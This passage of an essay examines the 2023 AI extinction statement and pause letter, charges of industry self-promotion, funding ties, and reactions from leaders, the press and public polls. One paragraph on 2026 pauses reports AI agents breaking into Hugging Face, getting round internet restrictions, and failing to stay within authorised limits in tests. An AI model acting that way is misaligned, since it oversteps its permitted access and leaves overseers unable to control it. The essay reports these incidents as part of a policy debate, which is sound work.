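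The signatories' defenders can reply that the arguments have been in print for years. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that giving a powerful machine a fixed objective is dangerous because engineers will leave out something people care about. He proposed building a machine that is unsure what people want, which would give it a reason to let them switch it off. In May 2023 Bengio published an essay on how AI systems could go rogue. He reasoned that intelligence isn't limited to brains, and that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon be ahead because computers have other advantages. If somebody then gave it goals that didn't fully include human welfare, it could do great harm in pursuing them. Critics who asked for arguments can dispute each step of these.

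These arguments are still vague about how people would die. Their defenders often reply that a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. This is a fair answer to the demand for details, but it works only if the machine is playing against us, which Russell and Bengio have to establish. Ng's comparison with aliens also has a weakness, since people are spending billions of dollars to develop AI and nobody is making a similar effort to bring aliens here.

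Ng was right that a list is no substitute for an argument, but most people can't do what he did. He has taught machine learning for years and could call the people who disagreed with him. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, calls trying to settle such disputes oneself extremely unpromising, because experts have the advantage of their training. A legislator who ignored all the names would have to judge Russell's and Ng's arguments directly, probably after only an afternoon's reading.

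### Worry as a reason to investigate

Suppose a patient has a lump, and one doctor thinks it may be cancer while another is sure it is harmless. She doesn't know which of them is right, and she can't work out from their disagreement how likely cancer is. She should still have a biopsy, because it does little harm compared with an untreated cancer. But she should not begin chemotherapy just because the worried doctor has won more prizes.

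The signatures on the extinction statement support about as much as the worried doctor's opinion does. Hundreds of people who understand how AI systems work, and who mostly seem sincere, think the danger deserves serious attention. That is a good reason to pay for research, test new models and listen to the arguments, even for someone who expects to find them weak. A similar list of astrologers would not be a good reason, because they have no expertise in AI.

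The list is no reason to believe that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, or any other figure. It also can't justify a measure as costly as halting AI development. Supporters of a halt need arguments about how likely the danger is and whether a halt would reduce it. People who investigate the question can also end up disagreeing. Ng and Bengio both looked for the other side's best arguments in 2023, and Bengio became more worried while Ng did not.

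## The charge of industry self-promotion

The extinction statement lists three chief executives, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, directly below Hinton and Bengio. Their companies were racing to build the technology it warns about. Ryan Calo, the law professor who thought most of the signatories were sincere, still asked in Undark why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". In *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times raised the same suspicion on the day of the launch, asking in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

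People who call the letters industry self-promotion may mean quite different things. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists these as ways that extinction talk can benefit companies. The main charges can be called advertising, bootlegging and lip service.

| Charge | What the company gains | What the company should do if the charge is true |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Customers and investors conclude that its AI is very powerful | Warn more as it has more to sell |
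| Bootlegging | Rules that smaller rivals can't afford to obey | Lobby for strict rules |
| Lip service | A responsible image | Warn in public and lobby against binding rules |

The bootlegging charge implies that a company lobbies for a law, and the lip service charge implies that it lobbies against it, so both can't be true of the same company and the same law. Critics often make both charges together, but some of what the companies asked governments for is on record.

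### Advertising

"Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo wrote, because a business that hears AI could end the world will be afraid of being left behind by it. Dave Karpf, a political scientist, makes the argument more fully. He thinks Silicon Valley depends on "futurity", a shared feeling about which companies are building the future, and that this matters more to share prices than products or profits do. AI companies therefore have to keep up the impression that their revolution will be enormous and arrive very soon. If a couple of months pass without a public conversation about it, somebody has to start one with a product demonstration, a manifesto or an open letter. Karpf doesn't deny that the models are getting much better, but he thinks engineers can make great progress while the promised transformation of the economy remains a fairy tale.

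Altman's record fits the charge of self-promotion badly. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, he had no AI product to advertise, yet he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was the most famous chatbot in the world, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His long essay on AI's future in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Fear may have helped him attract the money from Elon Musk and the idealistic researchers he needed in 2015, but that would make the warnings a way to recruit, and it implies that they became less useful once he had something to sell.

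Other companies did very well with the opposite message. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a journalist in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's value rose from about $420 billion to $3.4 trillion. Nvidia may have profited from other people's warnings, so its success doesn't refute Calo, but it does show that a company can get rich from AI without issuing such warnings itself.

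Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how novel the AI companies' trick is. It could equally be a sign that warning of catastrophe is a poor way to sell a product, since an industry with a strong case for doing so never did. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody wants electricity from a more dangerous reactor, while an AI model that can find security holes for a criminal can also find them for a bank.

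There is some evidence that the pitch has backfired. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that the public believed the executives' warnings and disliked them for it. That is an opinion column, though, and the companies may care more about impressing investors than the public.

If, as Karpf argues, the letters were meant to fill a lull in attention to AI, they should also have appeared during one. But the pause letter came out two weeks after GPT-4, and the extinction statement two months later, when AI was already getting plenty of attention. The companies did not organise either of them. Karpf counts the *AI 2027* scenario of 2025 as part of the same pattern, but its best-known author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and helped to write the "right to warn" letter against the company.

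The warnings probably make AI look powerful, but there is little evidence that the companies issue them for that reason. The charge is hardest to dismiss for Anthropic, which has presented itself since its founding as the careful AI company, so warning of AI's dangers can help its business.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the second charge a week after the extinction statement. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows a theory about who supports a ban on alcohol. Baptists make the moral argument for a ban because they think drink ruins people. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because they profit when the legal shops close.

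In the AI debate, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who would like rules that protect them from start-ups and freely released models. Andreessen cites the American banking reform of 2010 as an example of how this ends. Campaigners wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", the banks helped to shape the law, and the same banks are now much larger. This is called regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

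Andreessen's theory is cleverer than the usual accusation because it doesn't require Hinton to be lying. A bootlegger would gain more from a Nobel laureate who believed the warning than from one who had been bribed to give it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and once taught Altman, made a blunter charge in 2023. According to Business Insider, he claimed that the biggest technology companies hoped the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" would bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

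Andreessen has interests too, since his firm invests in start-ups that such rules might hurt. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, points out that he also sat on the board of Meta, which gave its AI models away and wanted to keep doing so. When Confino asked which "big companies" wanted a "government-protected cartel", the firm's spokesperson declined to name any. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* has since repeated the accusation against advocacy groups, and it also describes the firm's own political programme for "builders and innovators".

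In May 2023 the bootlegging charge looked plausible. Altman had just asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. He said soon afterwards that it should exempt small start-ups and less capable models, but that exemption would not have helped a start-up that wanted to build a rival to GPT-4. However, Emad Mostaque also signed the extinction statement, and a licensing system could easily have put his company, Stability AI, which was known for releasing its models freely, out of business.

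Later events went against the theory that the leading companies wanted government control because it would fall mainly on their rivals. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have covered only very expensive models. In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. The laws that California and New York did pass put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, roughly the opposite of a barrier to newcomers. In 2026 the Trump administration suspended Anthropic's two newest models for several weeks under export controls and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

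Anthropic's policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is the closest current example of bootlegging. The AI Daily Brief reported that in July 2026 nearly every large technology company signed a letter urging the administration to protect open-source AI. Anthropic did not sign (Willison 2026). Amodei instead called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. He gave national security reasons, but the crackdown would also protect Anthropic's sales. Even this is a mild case, since he added that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

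### Lip service

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing and told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days and signed the extinction statement later that month. DW reported that the statement's release coincided with a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials were due to discuss regulating AI.

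Three weeks later TIME published documents showing OpenAI's private requests to European officials. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page paper that the company sent them in September 2022. A draft of the Act might have classed general-purpose models as "high risk", which would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote. It asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for a person's work, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

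The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out that amendment and gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate" and complained that the company boasted about its safety measures but resisted having them written into law as a minimum. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses the paper as an example of regulatory capture.

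The documents are good evidence of a gap between OpenAI's public and private positions, but they have less to do with extinction than critics suggest. OpenAI sent its paper before ChatGPT existed and eight months before the extinction statement, and it argued that its models were useful and fairly safe, so talk of doom can't have won those concessions. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. A company can consistently think that GPT-3 can't hurt anyone much and that some later machine might kill everyone, though it might then have been expected to propose rules for the later machine. The Commission official who described OpenAI's first meeting in Brussels to TIME said that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

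Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings later helped weaken AI regulation in Europe. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He says she went on to push for watering down much of the AI Act. But he wrongly credits the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, when the Center for AI Safety published it, and he shows only that her push came after the warnings, not that they caused it. The final Act also has binding duties for the makers of the most capable models, which the Commission's first draft in 2021 did not. That fits the reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that companies lobby for self-regulation in any profitable market, and that fear of extinction gives governments an extra reason to refuse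 them.

SB 1047 is a fairer test than the AI Act because it was about catastrophic risk. A company that meant what its chief executive had signed might have negotiated changes to the bill and then supported it on balance, as Anthropic did, but OpenAI opposed it. This makes lip service the best supported of the three charges, at least for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The charge also fits Google, which signed through Hassabis and lobbied against the strictest European rules, but not Hinton, Bengio or Russell, who campaigned for SB 1047.

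### Actions in 2026

Andreessen advised people to watch what the worried AI builders did and ignore what they said. *Measuring the Machine* records a similar complaint about 2023, that some of the people asking for restraint ran the AI companies and could have stopped whenever they liked.

The companies reply that stopping alone would achieve nothing. A fisherman may sincerely want a limit on everyone's catch and still go out every morning, because if he stays at home the others will take his fish. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as in the same position. The argument is sound, but a company that didn't care about the risk could make it too. Readers can tell the two kinds of company apart by whether they support limits that somebody could enforce, and whether they ever hold back on their own.

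"Pacing the Frontier", the staff letter of July 2026, is weak evidence on both counts. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so by then Meta could no longer be counted on to take the opposing side. But signing did not oblige anyone to slow down. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduced, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". By September the language was stronger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

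The pauses are better evidence against the charge because they were expensive. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company deactivated the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. In August it stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI halted more training after another agent got round its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

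Karpf's essay appeared that July, before any of this, and criticised the economists' letter, "We Must Act Now". He thought its text was so bland that hardly any economist could disagree with it, and that its purpose was to put an urgent title above the names of Nobel laureates, some of them sceptics, so that newspapers would keep talking about the AI future. He presumably would have said the same of the staff letter that followed a little later. But nobody needed to manufacture excitement that summer, when AI models were breaking into companies and the government was holding back new releases. His theory explains why a company would endorse a letter much better than it explains why a company would stop training its products.

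He could answer that "too dangerous to release" is good publicity. Critics said this in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and released it nine months later. But GPT-2 was a research project, and OpenAI lost almost nothing by withholding it, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was a commercial product facing fierce competition.

OpenAI and Anthropic more likely paused for a less flattering reason. They had just suffered embarrassing security failures and faced angry victims and possible lawsuits, and any manufacturer in that position might stop production. The pauses are therefore good evidence that both companies take the loss of control of their own agents seriously. They aren't evidence that either company expects human extinction, and they don't offset OpenAI's earlier lobbying. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. If it later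 supports a specific bill that would cost it money, the charge of lip service will be much harder to make.

### Who pays the organisers

The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety sell no AI, but they depend on donors who have invested in it.

New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* called the Institute "Elon Musk-backed" when it covered the pause letter. Musk had given it $10 million in 2015, but its largest gift, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Musk also had a commercial interest in the pause. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and a six-month halt at OpenAI would have helped it catch up. The charge of commercial self-interest fits him better than it fits any other prominent signatory. However, he had been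 warning about AI since 2014, and he later supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder and funder of the Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Moskovitz and his wife supply most of the money for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in an arrangement that put Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Tallinn, Moskovitz, Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei are all on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories, which does not mention the first three's links to Anthropic.

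Readers should have been told that these donors had invested in Anthropic. But the donors were probably not using the letters to make money, because the organisers asked for things that did not suit the company. The pause letter, which Tallinn signed, would have stopped Anthropic's most advanced training along with everyone else's, and the Institute's 2025 statement would prohibit the kind of system Anthropic is trying to build. The Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking for it to be weakened. The donors seem to have both invested in Anthropic and paid for the warnings because they have long thought AI would be powerful and dangerous.

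Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had a more direct conflict of interest. He had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for security problems and might have gained customers from SB 1047. When opponents of the bill pointed this out in 2024, he gave up his shares and invited the venture capitalists on the other side to do the same.

### The professors

Andreessen thinks some people who seem sincerely worried about AI also have a financial motive, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them "to be doomers". Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, followed its link for universities and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI as well as some concerns. Karpf makes the point more fairly when he calls the economists' letter "a request for research funding". Calo expected the extinction statement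 to lead to workshops and to donations for computer science laboratories willing to use the right language.

Some academics do gain from concern about AI risk. Bengio now runs an organisation that depends on donations from people who fear AI, and young researchers can make a career in AI safety that did not exist in 2013, when Krueger started arguing with his labmates. But cancer doctors also earn their living from cancer, and that doesn't make the disease any less dangerous. Most of the professors who signed the extinction statement don't work on AI safety and had no grant to hope for. The signatories include physicists, philosophers, a professor of religion and several medical researchers.

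The first 49 names on a later copy of the list include 21 people who worked for companies and 22 academics, and most of the names further down are academics. The two groups overlap, since some professors list a second job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Anca Dragan, listed as a Berkeley professor, was leading AI safety at Google DeepMind by 2026.

The surveys are a better check, because anonymous respondents get no publicity for themselves or their employers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median chance of extinction, 5 per cent. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave 9 per cent. Andreessen might dismiss them as professional doomers, while Bengio might credit them with understanding the arguments.

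Even a proven motive would not show that the warning is false. An insurance salesman who warns a shopkeeper about fires wants to sell her a policy, but shops do burn down, and she would be sensible to ask the fire brigade instead. Similarly, a reader who distrusts the companies can discount everyone on the extinction statement who worked for one when they signed. That removes Altman, Amodei and Hassabis and leaves Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The same reader should also discount Huang and Andreessen when counting the people who say there is nothing to fear.

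## Legitimacy in the press, public opinion and government

In 2023 officials and editors had to decide how to treat the warnings long before anyone could settle the arguments about motive. An idea has legitimacy when officials and serious newspapers treat it as a proper subject, whether or not they believe it. Governments pay astronomers to track asteroids, though hardly any minister expects one to hit during his term. Widespread belief isn't enough to give an idea legitimacy, since millions of people believe in ghosts but governments don't treat them as a subject for policy.

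Legitimacy was also the organisers' aim, and Max Tegmark used the word "legitimize" when he invited Ramón Brena to sign the extinction statement.

### Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, took up the warning two weeks after the extinction statement appeared. He told reporters on 12 June that the alarm bells over generative AI were loudest from "the developers who designed it". He said they had called AI a threat to human existence on a par with nuclear war, and added, "We must take those warnings seriously" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*).

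He didn't name the statement, but his wording leaves little doubt that he meant it, and Massoud (2023) made the connection in The National. He also made the claim stronger, since the signatories had compared only the priority of reducing the risk. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented the warning as the uniform view of experts, who were in fact deeply divided. They also describe his proposals as a direct response to the statement, which is less convincing, because he had called the briefing to launch a paper about hate and lies on social media. He went on to say that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". He therefore treated extinction as a serious subject and raised the critics' main objection to it in the same speech.

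Ursula von der Leyen read out the whole 22-word statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September. Von der Leyen (2023) attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then asked for quick adoption of the AI Act and for a scientific panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups, which suggests that she thought the danger deserved a scientific panel but did not expect AI to kill everyone.

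Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement online when it came out and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In an October speech on AI at the Royal Society, he quoted the statement, then said that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He treated the warning as legitimate without endorsing it, arguing that if the companies building the most AI were warning about the risk themselves, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously".

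All three leaders mentioned the developers. Critics distrusted the statement because Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had signed it, but those signatures seem to have impressed officials at least as much as the professors' did. The officials treated the warning roughly as a judge treats testimony against interest, though none of them asked whether the companies might gain from it.

Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed the international panel of experts that led to Bengio's report, but he did not announce a law. The same day, Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation is "a very inexact process".

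### The Bletchley summit and the effect of ChatGPT

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration represented 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control", but it never uses the words "extinction" or "existential".

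It is hard to say how much of this the signatures caused. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had only just arrived, so governments would have been busy with AI that summer even if nobody had signed anything. On 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and mentions a new £100 million government taskforce on AI. Sunak was therefore already discussing the subject officially before the statement appeared, though with three men who were about to sign it.

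Guterres also pointed to the technology itself. In July 2023, in his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he said he had been "shocked and impressed" by generative AI. When he launched a UN advisory body on AI that autumn, he began, in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, with the past year's advances in chatbots, voice cloning and video, and recalled watching a fake video of himself speaking flawless Chinese.

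The chatbots probably put AI on the agenda, and the statement gave leaders a respectable sentence to quote about extinction. Without the statement, von der Leyen would still have promoted the AI Act, but she would probably not have used the word "extinction" in front of the European Parliament.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society, argue that well-known scientists lent the subject of AI extinction risk considerable legitimacy, and that it is now creating "political lock-in effects", meaning commitments that governments will find hard to undo. They cite von der Leyen's speech, and the choice of Bengio in 2024 to chair one of the groups writing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These are good examples of influence but weaker ones of lock-in, because a later Commission can ignore a speech and pick another chair.

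### What newspapers printed

On the day of the statement, CNN (2023) wrote in its media newsletter, "Human extinction. Think about that for a second." The next day the New Statesman, a British political weekly, published *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), about the government's light-touch approach. Hayward began with "We could all die" and moved straight on to what ministers proposed to do about it, treating human extinction as a question of policy.

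A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press, discussed the coverage. It reported that many experts found the warnings misplaced or premature, and that industry leaders had a "credibility problem" because they seemed to be advertising their own power. It quoted Emily Bender, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. She compared the signatories to the fake monsters in the *Scooby-Doo* cartoons and accused them of distracting people from data theft and bias. But the magazine reasoned that if experts were debating whether AI threatened human existence, that made it an existential question, and it concluded that journalists "may have to get used to covering it on such terms".

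The magazine then interviewed John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously. He said scientists and policy experts disagreed about whether superintelligence would ever exist, and that the board that sets the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock, its yearly estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe, had discussed those disagreements. The interviewer apologised for having the *Terminator* films in mind and asked Mecklin for his favourite film about the end of the world.

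Politicians could not control how newspapers reported their caution either. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) reported Sunak's hedged speech under a headline in which he "warns" of the danger. In the Spectator, Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a good nickname for him. Mocking coverage can still give a speech prominence, so ridicule does not rule out legitimacy.

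Studies that count coverage find less of it than these single articles might suggest. In 2023 a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database for items on AI and existential risk, and found over 2,000 in English since 2005. About 200 of them were in British newspapers, or roughly one a month across the entire national press. Interest rose noticeably from about 2017, well before the extinction statement.

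*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish press articles by the kind of AI risk they argued about. Only 11 were mainly about long-term risks such as extinction. Academics wrote eight of these, people with both industry and academic posts wrote two, and someone from industry wrote one. After ChatGPT, the number of articles on short-term risks rose much more than the number on long-term ones, and most articles made no core argument about risk. These are small numbers from one country, but they don't fit the theory that companies filled the newspapers with warnings of catastrophe.

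Studies of AI news in general disagree about how far companies shape it. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies that found the coverage largely led by industry. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023 that found more tension and doubt than scholars had assumed. Although newspapers did cover extinction risk, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares many countries, found that they emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks.

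### What the public thought of the sentence

Three days after the statement's release, the research organisation Rethink Priorities began surveying Americans about it. It recruited 2,503 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and kept the 2,407 who passed its attention checks. Because these volunteers are not typical Americans, the researchers measured how opinions varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, then used census-style figures to estimate the views of all American adults. They estimated that 59 per cent agreed with the statement, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral.

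Respondents also had to say how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 per cent, but the most common was about 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of people would have said zero. In an earlier poll that offered phrases instead of numbers, the organisation had estimated that 66 per cent of Americans considered extinction "not at all likely". Opinion can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks, so most people probably had no settled estimate and gave whatever answer the question made easy.

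About 68 per cent of respondents also said they worried about AI's effects on their daily lives "only a little bit" or less, almost the same as in April. If the signatures made the public more worried, the change was too small for this poll to detect. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reviews other research and reports that most people worry more about tangible problems such as losing their jobs.

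For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Another 23 per cent didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent thought it was not a threat yet. Some based their disagreement on mistaken beliefs, such as that AI can only do what somebody has programmed it to do.

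Many of the objectors seem to have disliked the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war more than the idea of reducing the risk. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." The Center's drafters chose the comparison to show how serious they were, but it may have lost them some support among the public, as it had with Brena.

Other groups have since answered the same question. The table includes two polls that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites for comparison.

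| Date | Who answered | Number | Agreed with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | US adults (Rethink Priorities) | 2,407 | 59% |
| July 2023 | US voters (YouGov for the AI Policy Institute) | 1,001 | 70% |
| 2024 | Harvard undergraduates | 273 | About 40% |
| March 2026 | Audience at a Harvard talk, before it began | 89 | 93% |
| March 2026 | The same audience afterwards | 89 | 96% |

This doesn't establish a rising trend, because the populations are so different. Students at one university and people who attended a March evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not representative of voters.

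The Harvard event is still interesting because the audience's views shifted during it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 and put the main objections to him. Agreement with the statement was already 93 per cent and had little room to rise, but the share who agreed strongly went from 73 to 85 per cent. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

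Soares and Kestin ran the survey themselves, no comparison group heard a different talk, and only about half of the 180 people present completed both questionnaires. The results show that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, at least immediately afterward, but they don't measure the effect of signatures. To measure what Hinton's name adds, researchers would have to show the same sentence to two random groups, with the famous names for only one of them. None of the polls in the table did this.

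### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. It argued that such talk suited technology companies and hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing. Bender and many others agreed. Computer Weekly reported that a panel at the Royal Society made a similar complaint about Sunak's government on the eve of his speech. The panel included Ben Brooks of Stability AI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement.

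*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks down the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps. Such talk is supposed to increase hype and investment, give technology executives a dominant role in policy, and let companies steer the discussion towards the future. For each step, the objection must also show that talk of extinction caused the effect and that the effect reduces attention to present harms. Investors, for example, had an obvious reason to put money into AI after ChatGPT, regardless of any talk of extinction. The companies also worry a good deal about immediate harms, because those can damage their brands.

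In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested one version of the objection that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. If people can worry about only so much, those who read about catastrophe should have become less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. Instead, they became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants far more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and official attention.

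People can worry about two things at once, but a minister can spend £100 million only once, and a parliament has limited time to debate bills. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while critics object to years of coverage.

Britain looks like the critics' best case because it spent heavily on testing the most advanced models and passed no general law on AI, but the extinction statement can't have caused either decision. The government had decided against creating a new AI regulator in March 2023, and had announced the £100 million before the statement came out. Sunak did later use uncertainty as an excuse, asking in a speech how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". That is a fair question about superintelligence, but it's a poor reason not to regulate software that rejects job applicants because of their race. The speech may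 therefore have made an existing reluctance to regulate look more responsible.

The European Union is a counterexample to the objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms, since von der Leyen quoted the statement in support of a law that mostly deals with them. The Bletchley declaration lists bias, privacy and fairness before catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said in May that regulators could manage both kinds of risk. They can, but the most important version of the objection is that officials who took up extinction did less about everything else, and nobody has yet measured whether they did.

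### Who still calls it science fiction

The organisers had collected signatures to counter the dismissal of AI risk as science fiction, but only 2.9 per cent of the Americans who disagreed with the statement, or about ten people, gave that reason. One thought the signatories "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Others may have had the same thought without writing it down, and the charge may have been more common earlier, since the survey took place six months after ChatGPT's release. Even so, a campaigner who wanted to persuade the remaining sceptics in 2023 would have done better to explain why AI should matter as much as climate change, and why it is worth acting before the danger arrives.

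Jensen Huang's complaint about the scientists showed that the charge has not gone away. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers argue about AI risk, found two speakers who attributed the public's fear to fiction and culture, and a third who thought talk of a superintelligent uprising hid the harm AI was already doing.

People who compare AI takeover to science fiction now often feel obliged to add something to the comparison. Bareis and colleagues begin by remarking that takeover scenarios may sound like "the plot of science-fiction blockbusters", but they mention this because governments are acting on those scenarios. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold claims with little support, and several authors who assumed that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious. Their verdict is harsh, but they reached it by reading the arguments, which the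 2009 panel barely discussed in its report.
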